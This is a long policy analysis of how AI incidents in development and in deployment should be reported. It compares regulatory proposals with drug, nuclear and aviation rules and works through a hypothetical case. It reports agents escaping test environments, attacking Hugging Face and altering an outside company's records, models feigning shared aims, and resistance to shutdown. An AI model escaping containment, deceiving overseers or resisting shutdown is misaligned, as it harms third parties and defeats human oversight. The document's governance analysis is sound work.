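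Regulators in different countries may also need to compare reports. On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot that would begin with common incident categories and an agreed set of information to share, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

The affected party needs the report most urgently and is the reader least interested in AI. A company whose server an agent has altered wants to know which machine was affected, when, and whether the agent could get back in. It doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. The developer should contact the company before confirming the incident, because the company can often check the facts faster than anyone else.

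Other developers need enough detail to look for the same problem in their own records, and the test conditions matter more to them than the damage. Customers need a notice only if the fault affects a released product, as Anthropic's training error affected Claude Opus 4.6. The notice should also tell them how to report symptoms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

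Public reports have the most varied audience. Hoefer points out that evaluators, insurers, standards bodies and courts can all use incident reports, and that this makes candour risky. A good report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish the same facts. Companies will be tempted to omit what their staff knew beforehand, but OpenAI's missed warning signs were among the most important facts to emerge about the Hugging Face attack. A victim's request for anonymity and the risk of teaching attackers a method are good reasons to withhold something from the public, but embarrassment is not.

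### Fields for both kinds of failure

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that a developer, a deployer, a user or a third party could fill in. Most of it works for failures in development as well as in deployment:

| Part of the form | Fields | Suitable for a development failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Report details | Initial, follow-up or final report; incident number; date sent | Yes |
| Reporter | Name, affiliation, role, contact details | Yes |
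| Timeline | Start, detection and end dates | Mostly, but it lacks the dates of confirmation and of notice to victims |
| Description | What the system did or failed to do, without explaining why | Yes |
| System | Model name and version, release date, intended and actual use, autonomy and tools, known limitations and safeguards, type of model, interactions with other systems | Partly, because an unreleased model has no release date |
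| Impact | Who or what the incident affected and how, types of harm, numbers of users and non-users, economic damage | Partly, because there may be no users |
| Causes | Suspected factors, such as data, the model, its setting, user behaviour or the organisation | Yes |

The reporter marks each date, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body assigns the incident a number so it can link later reports to the first. Both features would have suited the 2026 cases, because the companies kept learning more after their first notices.

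The form is weaker on when an incident ends. Sidhu and colleagues criticise the European Commission's template for not defining this, and they use the date the system returned to normal functioning. In the invented case of the stray test, the agent might have stopped within an hour, while the warehouse company's stock records stayed wrong for weeks. A report needs separate dates for the end of the agent's activity and the end of the harm.

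The template also shows that its designers had released products in mind. Its list of intended uses includes hiring, medical diagnosis and facial recognition, but a developer reporting a failed safety test would have to tick "other". A form for both kinds of failure could begin by asking whether the model was in training, under evaluation, in internal use or available to customers, then show the fields that apply:

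| Only for development failures | Only for deployment failures |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the saved version of the model) and stage of training | Release date and the versions customers were using |
| Purpose of the test or task, and who ran it | The customer's settings and instructions |
| Safeguards that the developer had reduced or switched off | Safeguards that the product should have had |
| What the model was supposed to be able to reach, and what it did reach | Number of users affected, and their share of all users |
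| Other models that share the training or test setup | Whether customers can return to an earlier version |
| Number of similar runs, and how many the developer has searched | Number of complaints, and when they began |

For a few failures, the report needs the information from both columns. In the invented case of the misplaced decimal point, it would have to identify the training run with the faulty scoring code and the veterinary practices that received wrong doses.

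### Periodic reports on internal use

An incident form is useful only after someone has noticed an incident. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose a standard for the periodic reports on internal use that California and New York require and EU rules arguably require too. The reports would go mainly to the regulator, and the public would get a redacted summary.

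Their reports would cover two threats. The first is autonomous misbehaviour, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The second is insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse, steal or sabotage a model. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse or the theft of model weights. For each threat the developer would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity:

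| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misbehaviour | Scores on capability tests, contribution to real research, ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when the model appears to be unwatched, cheating on training tasks, misbehaviour seen in internal use | Permissions, monitoring, tests of the controls |
| Insiders | Extra help with weapons or hacking compared with public models | Staff vetting, past security violations | Number of people with each level of access, logging |

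The developer would use this evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first, because models keep becoming more capable. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that can fail in unforeseen ways. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developer's aims.

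A decision tree determines when a report is due:

1. The developer asks whether the internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. This could be because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad motives harder to rule out. If the answer is no, the proposal adds no further duty.
2. If the answer is yes, the developer asks whether its previous safety case still holds. If the case no longer holds, or none exists, the developer sends a full report within 14 days. If only part of it has failed, a shorter update on that part is due in the same time.
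3. If the safety case still holds, the developer asks whether three months have passed since its last report. If so, it sends a quarterly report, which may largely repeat the previous one.

The quarterly report is a backstop for cases where a developer makes changes that each seem unimportant, such as adding a tool one week and a permission the next, but that together make the system much riskier than when the developer assessed it.

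The second step connects periodic reports to incidents, because a significant and unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case. Delaney and colleagues set a deliberately low threshold for including misbehaviour seen during internal use, so near misses would appear. They also want developers to consider serious misbehaviour by other companies' models and explain why they do not expect it in their own. Every developer following this standard would have had to address the attack on Hugging Face.

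However, the proposal excludes failures in which a model lacks the ability to do a task properly. If the hypothetical model that deleted two months of research records had misunderstood what "tidy" meant, the loss might not appear in the report, even though the same permissions could let a malicious model do far more damage.

Delaney and colleagues also say that a report should present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. They would put information about insiders in a confidential annex, because describing how a company monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee avoid detection.

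Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cover similar ground but define the subject differently. They include any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Their disclosure table has four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities diverge, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of the computing power the company spends on running models internally.
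- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards exist, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses are prohibited, what rules staff follow, which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, and how often it reviews its practices.

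If a company will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, how its internal models are more capable than its public ones, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that humans review.

Charnock and colleagues prefer to put these answers in a standalone report rather than in the system card for the developer's next model. Using the system card would be convenient, but it need only cover the internal work that contributed to the released model, so other work, such as continuing research or testing, could go unreported. They suggest a new report after any significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days, with a high-level public version and a more detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators. Their case for a standalone report is persuasive, especially for a model that the company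 never releases.

Disclosure carries risks. For example, if a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might accelerate their own. Charnock and colleagues think that summaries could reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify what a developer writes. Outside assessment is one way to check such claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to assess their most capable internal models.

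The two proposals differ on comparisons with other models. Delaney and colleagues would accept an argument that an internal model adds little risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies will excuse weak governance by pointing to competitors with worse governance. Showing that a model adds little risk also becomes easier as public systems grow more dangerous, so a report should state the model's absolute risk as well.

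Both proposals give too little weight to simple counts. Charnock and colleagues say that details of recent incidents would help outsiders judge how often risks materialise, but their table doesn't include the number of incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, most with no known harm, according to an Axios story relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. No regulator could read a separate report on each, but a periodic report could give the total for each type, the number of runs searched and the conditions of those runs. The conditions affect how far a rate can be generalised. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way, so that rate is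 a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary work.

### Sharing among companies

Developers already have a private channel for some warnings. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information in three categories, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
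- **Threats** of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including information about likely attackers.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, advanced hacking or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations and preparing for incidents. The Forum also created legal protections for intellectual property and against breaches of competition law. Concerns about either might otherwise deter rivals from exchanging technical information.

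Outsiders know little about how much members use the agreement. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute described the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says this supported their efforts to make models safer, but doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a failure that a warning prevented. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies. The update predates the intrusions of summer 2026, so it can't show whether members warned each other about them. Anthropic, a member, began its own search only after OpenAI, another member, published a notice.

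The three categories also fit development failures imperfectly. An agent's escape from a test might count as a flaw or a capability of concern. A contractor's mistaken internet connection is harder to place, although it may be the detail another company can act on fastest.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a newer proposal, would fit better. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia published plans for it on August 4, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft that includes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single vendor controls. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue. A warning to other developers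 therefore has to describe the model's behaviour. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable part because companies never publish them.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That is a fair concern for early warnings, but a company that has damaged someone else's system should still have to tell the victim or the authorities, even if it has already told its competitors in confidence.

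### One incident, five documents

Suppose the stray test happens in 2027, when all three state laws are in force. On day 0, an unreleased model under evaluation alters stock records on a warehouse company's server. On day 40, the developer searches old transcripts and finds that the model probably reached a real system. On day 43, engineers confirm it. The developer operates in California, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

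Nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive its developer, so the state laws would probably not require a report. The EU's rules might not apply either, because the model is unreleased. The table shows when each report would be due if the incident qualified.

| Rule or proposal | What starts the clock | Clock starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery | Day 40, or day 43 if discovery means confirmation | Day 55 or 58 |
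| New York | Determination or reasonable belief | Day 40, or day 43 on the looser reading | Day 43 or 46 |
| Illinois | Reasonable belief | Day 40 | Day 43 |
| EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement, including reasonable suspicion | Day 40 | Day 45 |
| IAPS proposal | Failure of the safety case | Day 43 | Day 57 |

The October guidance sets no fixed deadline for any reader, so no deadline starts running on day 0. The warehouse company may have duties of its own, for example if the server held personal information, and the developer's notice could start the deadlines for those duties.

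The developer writes to the warehouse company on day 40:

> An AI agent we were testing probably changed stock records on your server [address] between 02:10 and 02:50 on [date]. We do not yet know which records, or whether it did anything else. Please preserve your logs and compare your records with a backup from the previous day. We have stopped the test and will share our record of the agent's actions with your security team. You can reach [name] at any hour on [number].

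On day 43 it sends the regulator a first notice:

> This is an initial report. An unreleased model, checkpoint 14, altered 312 stock records at a company unconnected with the test. We were evaluating the model with reduced safeguards on a contractor's machine that had internet access by mistake. We know that the activity began and ended on day 0. We detected it on day 40, told the company that day, and confirmed it on day 43. We know of no injuries. We do not know the financial loss or the end date of the harm, and we are investigating why the agent behaved this way. We have stopped all tests with this setup and will send the next update on day 57.

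The message to other developers follows on day 44:

> This report is for safety and security teams only. During a hacking test, an agent used an unintended internet connection and altered a real server. Our alerts missed it because they did not cover the contractor's machines. We recommend checking your contractors' machines for outside connections and searching old transcripts for addresses outside the test network. We can supply our search method.

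The public postmortem appears on day 50:

> On [date], an AI agent we were testing altered 312 stock records at a company that had no part in the test. The company has restored them and traced 19 late deliveries to the errors. We failed to notice for 40 days because we did not monitor our contractor's machines, which we now do. We do not yet know why the agent continued after reaching a real system. So far we have searched 8,000 of 26,000 similar runs and found no other case. The company has asked us not to name it.

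Under the IAPS proposal, the failed safety case brings the next periodic report forward to day 57:

> Our last report wrongly argued that this model had no opportunity to harm outsiders because we isolated its test machines. We have now searched all 26,000 runs. In one, the agent altered an outside system, and in three others it reached the internet but changed nothing. Staff may not use the model with network access until an outside evaluator has tested the new controls. The strongest objection to our conclusion is that the search relied on web addresses and could have missed damage inside our own network.

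The developer sends customers nothing because none of them can use the model. It would notify them if its engineers found the same behaviour in a released model. The three near misses appear only in the last document, and on their own they would not have triggered any of the legal deadlines in the table.

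## How do other industries separate reports on building from reports on operating?

The rules that would apply to the stray test are new, and companies have little experience using them together. American regulators of medicines, nuclear power and aviation have had decades to decide who reports a fault in something a company is still building and who reports one in something already in use. Each industry has separate rules for the two situations, but both kinds of report go to the same agency: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

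| Setting | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or other evidence of significant risk | FDA and all participating investigators | 15 days from deciding that the information qualifies; 7 days from receiving it, to the FDA, if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening |
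| Approved drugs | The company that holds the approval | A serious, unexpected event, whatever the cause | FDA | 15 days from receiving the information; other events every quarter for three years, then every year |
| Reactor construction | The holder of the permit or licence | A defect or rule violation that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a significant breakdown in quality assurance | NRC | Up to 60 days to evaluate and 5 working days to inform a senior officer, then 2 days for a first notice and 30 for a written one |
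| Operating reactors | The plant's licence holder | Emergencies, required shutdowns, seriously degraded safety and other listed events | NRC | 1, 4 or 8 hours for urgent events; a written report within 60 days of discovery |
| Aircraft manufacturing | The holder of the approved design | A defect that has caused, or could cause, a listed danger such as an engine failure | FAA | 24 hours from determining that it occurred |
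| Airline operation | The airline | Listed failures, and any others that the airline thinks may endanger a flight | FAA | 96 hours from the end of each daily reporting period |

### Medicines

*IND safety reporting*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for trials conducted under an IND, an application to test a new drug on people. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills a patient or puts one in hospital. It is unexpected if it does not appear in the investigator brochure, which lists the known risks for the doctors running the trial. A warning that similar drugs have caused liver damage does not make liver damage an expected effect of the drug being tested. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would still have to report a deceptive model even if the model's system card had said that language models sometimes deceive people.

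During a drug trial, the sponsor reports a reaction only if there is evidence that the drug caused it. One case may be enough if the injury is rare and doctors strongly associate it with drugs. For a common problem, the sponsor must compare how often it occurs in patients who took the drug and in a control group. After approval, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the company to report a serious and unexpected event whether or not it thinks the drug was the cause.

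One plausible reason for the difference is that a trial produces detailed records and often has a control group, while a doctor who sees one sick patient may not be able to tell what caused the illness. Similarly, an AI developer has the transcripts of its own tests, so a regulator can ask it for evidence that its model was involved. A customer usually can't provide that evidence, so the regulator should accept the customer's report without it.

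A sponsor must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, so a report can be due before any patient has been harmed. The bill in Congress that would make AI developers report dangerous capabilities follows a similar principle.

Even in an established system, it can be unclear when a reporting deadline starts. FDA's drug trial regulation gives a sponsor 15 days from determining that the information qualifies, but the agency's *IND Application Reporting* page counts the 15 days from when the sponsor receives it. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, which could cause the same disagreement. For unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions in trials, the FDA regulation starts the seven-day period at receipt, so a company gains no time by debating whether the case qualifies.

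If a company runs a new trial under an IND of a drug that is already on sale, it has to follow the reporting rules for both trials and marketed drugs. This would be a useful precedent for a case like the Hugging Face breach, which involved both a released model and an unreleased one. Under a similar rule for AI, testing a released model would add a second reporting duty to the existing one.

### Nuclear power

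A reactor cannot melt down while it is being built, but a bad weld made during construction may fail 20 years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires builders to report significant deficiencies that could make operation less safe at any time in the plant's expected life. eCFR's *Conditions of construction permits, early site permits, combined licenses, and manufacturing licenses* gives the builder up to 60 days to evaluate a possible defect. A builder that needs longer must describe the problem in an interim report and state when it will finish the evaluation.

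The builder must also report a significant breakdown in quality assurance that could have produced a defect in an important component, even if it produced none. For example, if inspectors skipped their checks on safety-critical welds for a month, the builder might have to report this even if every weld later turned out to be sound.

No AI rule in force is clearly equivalent to the nuclear one, although several of the failures of 2026 were of this kind, including Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters. Another example is a test machine accidentally connected to the internet. A similar rule would require the developer to report the connection when it was discovered, whether or not an agent had used it.

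Builders must also state in their purchasing documents, where applicable, that the reporting rules cover the parts they are buying, so suppliers know about the duty before anything goes wrong. An AI developer could do the same in its contracts with evaluation firms.

Once a plant is running, the deadlines are much shorter. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the operator to report an emergency within one hour, a shutdown required by the plant's safety rules within four, and a seriously degraded principal safety barrier within eight. The operator must also notify the NRC within four hours if it plans a press release about an event that affects public health or safety, so the NRC should not have to learn of the event from the news. While a reported event continues, the operator must immediately report any plant behaviour it does not understand.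 A similar rule for AI might have discouraged Anthropic's premature diagnosis of its July intrusions.

The operating rules have a narrow exception for tests. An operator does not have to report a safety system that switches on as part of a planned test sequence, but the exception does not apply if the system switches on unexpectedly during the same test. California's exception for deception during an AI evaluation would work better if regulators read it the same way. A developer would not have to report deception that a test was designed to produce, but it might have to report deception that nobody had planned for.

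The longer written report helps connect the operator with the builder. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the operator to name the manufacturer and model of each component that failed, explain how staff discovered the failure, and mention similar events at the same plant. Reportable events can include discovering a mistake in design or construction. In the invented case of the misplaced decimal point, a comparable report would identify the model that recommended the wrong doses, and the developer could then trace the error to its scoring code.

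These rules also show that a reporting threshold can be too low. *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) reduced or ended the reporting of events of "little or no safety significance", but kept the reports the NRC needed to maintain reactor safety or respond to public concern. The threshold in California's AI law, by contrast, is too high.

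### Aviation

Aviation separates reports mainly by company rather than by stage. The FAA requires the holder of an approved aircraft design to report defects that have caused any of 13 listed dangers, including fires, brake failures and toxic gas in the cabin. The holder must also report a defect that could cause one of these dangers, but only if the faulty product "has left its quality system". A manufacturer that finds a cracked part in its factory and scraps it does not have to report it under this rule.

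This makes the aviation rule a poor model for most failures in AI training. A developer that catches a problem before release could say that its quality system had worked. But the rule's wording would suit an agent that escapes its test environment, because the fault has then left the developer's control even though the product is not on sale.

Airlines report failures separately from manufacturers. The FAA's *Service difficulty reports* forbids anyone to withhold a report because some information is missing, and the airline adds the rest later. An airline that also holds the design approval does not have to report a failure again if it has already reported it as a manufacturer. The eCFR has a parallel rule for smaller commercial operators. AI developers that use their own models are in a similar position, and one report could cover both roles if it contains the information each requires.

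Findings from airlines also go back to the manufacturer. If an airline's report or an accident investigation shows that a product is unsafe because of its design or manufacture, the FAA can ask the manufacturer what its own investigation found and how it plans to correct the defect. If existing aircraft need a repair, the manufacturer must supply the data the FAA needs to order it. An AI regulator with similar powers could ask a developer which other models share a fault and what it plans to do about them.

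The FAA also requires closer monitoring at first for some new combinations of aircraft and engine that airlines will fly far from the nearest airport. The manufacturer must track and resolve every problem of the types on a special list during the first 250,000 engine-hours flown worldwide. For two-engine aircraft, it must continue until the rate of engine shutdowns in flight is low enough and stable. Drug companies report every quarter for the first three years after approval. AI developers could also report more often just after a release, but it would be better to base that period on use, as in aviation, than on a fixed length of time, because a popular model can receive more use in a week than a specialised one does in a year.

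The FAA's mandatory reports come from companies. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can also report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. Before NASA shares the lessons, it removes details that would identify the person who reported. NASA does not license pilots or regulate airlines, so people can admit a mistake without writing directly to the agency that could punish them. Gailmard and colleagues cite NASA's work on near misses in their proposal for AI.

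A similar system for AI could receive a report from an engineer who stopped an agent just before it deleted a live database. Such a report would be harder to keep anonymous than one about a flight. Thousands of flights take off every day, but only a few companies train the largest models, and colleagues might identify the writer from an unusual failure alone.

### Apollo's proposal for AI

Apollo Research, which studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues for a national AI incident regime in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The paper compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and "dual-use research of concern" (life-science research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm). It calls all four fields "security-critical" because a worst-case failure in any of them could quickly kill thousands of people or more.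 It concludes that the existing regimes in the other three fields are likely to be good templates for AI.

Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) summarises the proposal, which has three parts:

1. Before anything goes wrong, the developer writes a "national security case", a safety case limited to threats to national security, for each frontier system it deploys. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument counts as an incident.
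2. After discovering an incident, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours. If necessary, the agency coordinates the response of other departments, for example by bringing together experts on AI and biological weapons.
3. The agency can then investigate the cause, demand documents and some access to the model's internal workings, and require developers to improve their safety and security procedures.

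The definition of an incident is the most original part. It could cover a near miss, because it does not require injuries or a minimum amount of damage. If OpenAI had written a case claiming that its test environments could contain its agents, the first escape in the spring of 2026 would have weakened that claim, so OpenAI would have had to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering the escape. That would probably have been weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

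But Apollo asks for a safety case only for systems that a developer deploys, so the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might not have had one. Delaney and colleagues' later proposal would close this gap by requiring safety cases for risky internal systems. A developer could also protect itself by making vague claims that are hard to weaken, so someone outside the company would need to review the case before an incident.

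Apollo's comparison supports having a national regime more than it supports any particular design. The potential for thousands of deaths is a good reason to give the government fast warnings and investigators with real powers. CSET also modeled its proposed AI investigation agency on the investigative boards in transport. But the three industries in the table have very different deadlines despite their similar worst cases. An aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours from confirming a reportable failure, while a reactor builder can spend two months evaluating one. Much of that difference probably reflects how soon the fault could hurt somebody.

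### Where the comparison fails

Patients in a drug trial normally agree to take part, and they receive the drug under a protocol that others have reviewed in advance. The sponsor can also warn the investigators who treat them. A reactor under construction is not running, so the builder has time to investigate a defect before the public is at risk.

An AI model can harm people who never agreed to take part in its development while it is still being trained or tested. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test, and Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police too late to warn them the way a clinical trial's sponsor warns its doctors. Research on dangerous pathogens may be a closer comparison than medicines or reactor construction, because a laboratory accident can infect outsiders long before there is any product.

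A 60-day evaluation period would therefore be too long for many AI development failures. It would be reasonable for the leaked exam, where the only damage was a worthless test score. In the stray test, an agent had access to a real company's server, so the developer was closer to the position of a plant operator. Deadlines for AI should depend on what the model could reach at the time. A developer could have weeks to study a fault in an isolated model, but only hours or a few days to give a first notice if the model could act on outside systems. If the developer does not know whether the isolation worked, it should use the shorter deadline.

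A company also needs a regulator's permission to sell a drug or run a reactor, and the FDA may withdraw its approval of a drug if the company fails to keep the required records and make its reports. American AI developers need no comparable licence to train a model. California can fine them for failing to report, but a fine is a much weaker threat than the loss of a product, so copying the older industries' forms and deadlines would not give developers the same incentive to report.

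Several of the older rules do not depend on the product being harmless during development. One agency can receive both kinds of report and link them. A developer can report a failed safeguard before it causes damage, and its contracts can require evaluation firms to pass on what they find. Deployers can send their evidence to the company that built the model. The rule for trials of approved drugs would be particularly useful for AI because developers keep testing their models after release. An incident in such a test should count under both sets of rules, and one report should be enough if it contains everything that both require.

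## Should development failures have a reporting channel of their own?

The American agencies that regulate medicines, reactors and aircraft each have separate reporting rules for development and for use, but each agency receives both kinds of report. For AI, a government has three main options. It could give development failures a confidential channel of their own. It could run one regime for a model's whole life and decide which events companies must report by how severe they are. Or it could require reports only of harm after release and let companies share earlier failures voluntarily. No existing proposal matches any of these options exactly, and some combine parts of two.

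### Different information for different readers

An early proposal came from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and two of the other authors worked there, so the proposal may partly reflect what a developer would accept. It sorts information into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
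|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, training data and objectives, how people use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security, and occasions when internal procedures failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

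Despite its name, the first category mostly covers how a company builds and sells its models. Failures belong in the second category, whether they happen before or after release. The framework therefore separates reports by who reads them rather than by whether they concern development or deployment.

Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. This rule gives companies a reason to join and stops them from benefiting from their competitors' disclosures while disclosing nothing themselves.

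To protect trade secrets, a report to other developers would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. That would work well for a scam someone ran with a released chatbot, but badly for many development failures, where the training method may be the cause. A developer that found a bug in its scoring code could hardly warn anyone without describing how it scores its models. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and do not draw a precise line between them.

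The paper describes two ways to put the framework into practice. In the voluntary version, developers would commit in advance. Each might pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as the company took part in good faith. Reports to competitors could omit the company's name, but government bodies with good security would see it. In the mandatory version, the law would protect companies from liability for taking part, fund the expertise the government needs, and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Developers could begin voluntarily while legislators worked on the mandatory version.

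Kolt and colleagues leave open when a report would be due. It could be due a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses a capability or risk threshold. Only the threshold would work for a model that the developer never releases.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, published on September 18, 2026, responds to that summer's failures. The public learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies, the businesses that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, and GovAI infers that those rules have important gaps. The brief makes seven recommendations, and the right-hand column illustrates what each might have changed.

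| Recommendation | Possible effect on the cases of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report its agents' earlier escapes before they attacked Hugging Face |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have argued that an unreleased model was exempt |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators might have examined May and June as well as one week in July |
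| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic might have had a list of suspicious chats from the platforms without biological-weapons filters |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies that stayed silent might have come forward |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers might have checked their own tests before OpenAI published anything |

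A legislature that adopted only one of the first two recommendations could still miss a case like the Hugging Face breach. California's law already covers models in training and internal use, but officials decided that the breach fell below its threshold, so California has more to gain from the first recommendation. The EU has more to gain from the second, because the main doubt there was whether the Act applied to an unreleased model.

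GovAI wants independent investigations because outsiders need to understand why AI systems misbehave, which they cannot learn from a short notice. The voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. This matters most for development failures, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A law would have to define "sufficiently serious", and someone other than the developer should apply the definition.

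The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is one possible model. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to cooperate with it because it has no regulatory power and because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

### Who holds each position?

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA comes closest to a separate channel. It recommends that developers report to the government control incidents and near misses that occur during training and evaluation. But reporting is voluntary, and the guidance does not recommend a general confidential channel for all development failures. California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use are also separate from its incident reports, but they do not have to mention specific failures.

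According to Hoefer, a collection of reports on development failures could show which safeguards fail repeatedly, which ones catch the failures, and which events look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. A regulator cannot learn the last of these from released products alone, because it would never see the alarming tests that led to no harm.

GovAI is closest to the second position, since it would extend existing rules to every stage. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also use one definition for a model's whole life. It lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California but does not require an injury for stolen weights or loss of control. Three of the four kinds could therefore be reportable before anyone was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control. In September the bill was still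 before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

The bill's wording could still exclude some development failures. It covers models that a company makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer might argue that a model in a closed test is neither made available nor used in such commerce. That argument would be weak if the model had attacked a company over the internet, but stronger for a near miss inside the developer's own network.

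Representative Moran's bill would achieve a similar result in a different way. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would choose which models the rules cover, and even a model's failed attempt to resist being shut down could qualify as a reportable incident. The bill also protects sensitive information in the reports. Confidentiality does not require a separate channel, because a single reporting system can keep some of its reports secret.

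A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would create a single hub for confirmed harms and for situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities.

No one clearly holds the third position. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest, because it would reserve formal reports for events that meet concrete thresholds and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. But it divides events by severity, not by stage, so a test that badly damaged an outside company could require a report even though the model was unreleased. The Stanford proposal for adverse event reporting concentrates on events after release, mainly because earlier testing cannot reveal every failure. That is a good reason to collect reports after release, but not to ignore the failures that testing did reveal.

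The Frontier Model Forum also wants companies with reporting duties to help write the definitions. Their advice would be useful because they know which events they can detect from their logs, but they have an interest in keeping the list of reportable events short.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides, and identified seven choices that anyone designing a system has to make. The most important is the system's goal. It can help people learn from failures, or it can hold companies responsible for them. The two goals usually lead to different answers on the other choices:

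| Choice | Usual answer for learning | Usual answer for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | An agency that cannot punish anyone | A regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security, often in separate systems | The same |
| How far the event went | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Often voluntary | Mandatory for companies |
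| Identity of the reporter | Protected | Known to the regulator if the reporter is a company |
| What happens next | The agency shares the lessons | Audits, orders or penalties |

The stage at which a failure happened is not one of the seven choices, perhaps partly because Wei and Heim wrote mainly about governance after deployment. But their findings suggest a different way to divide reports.

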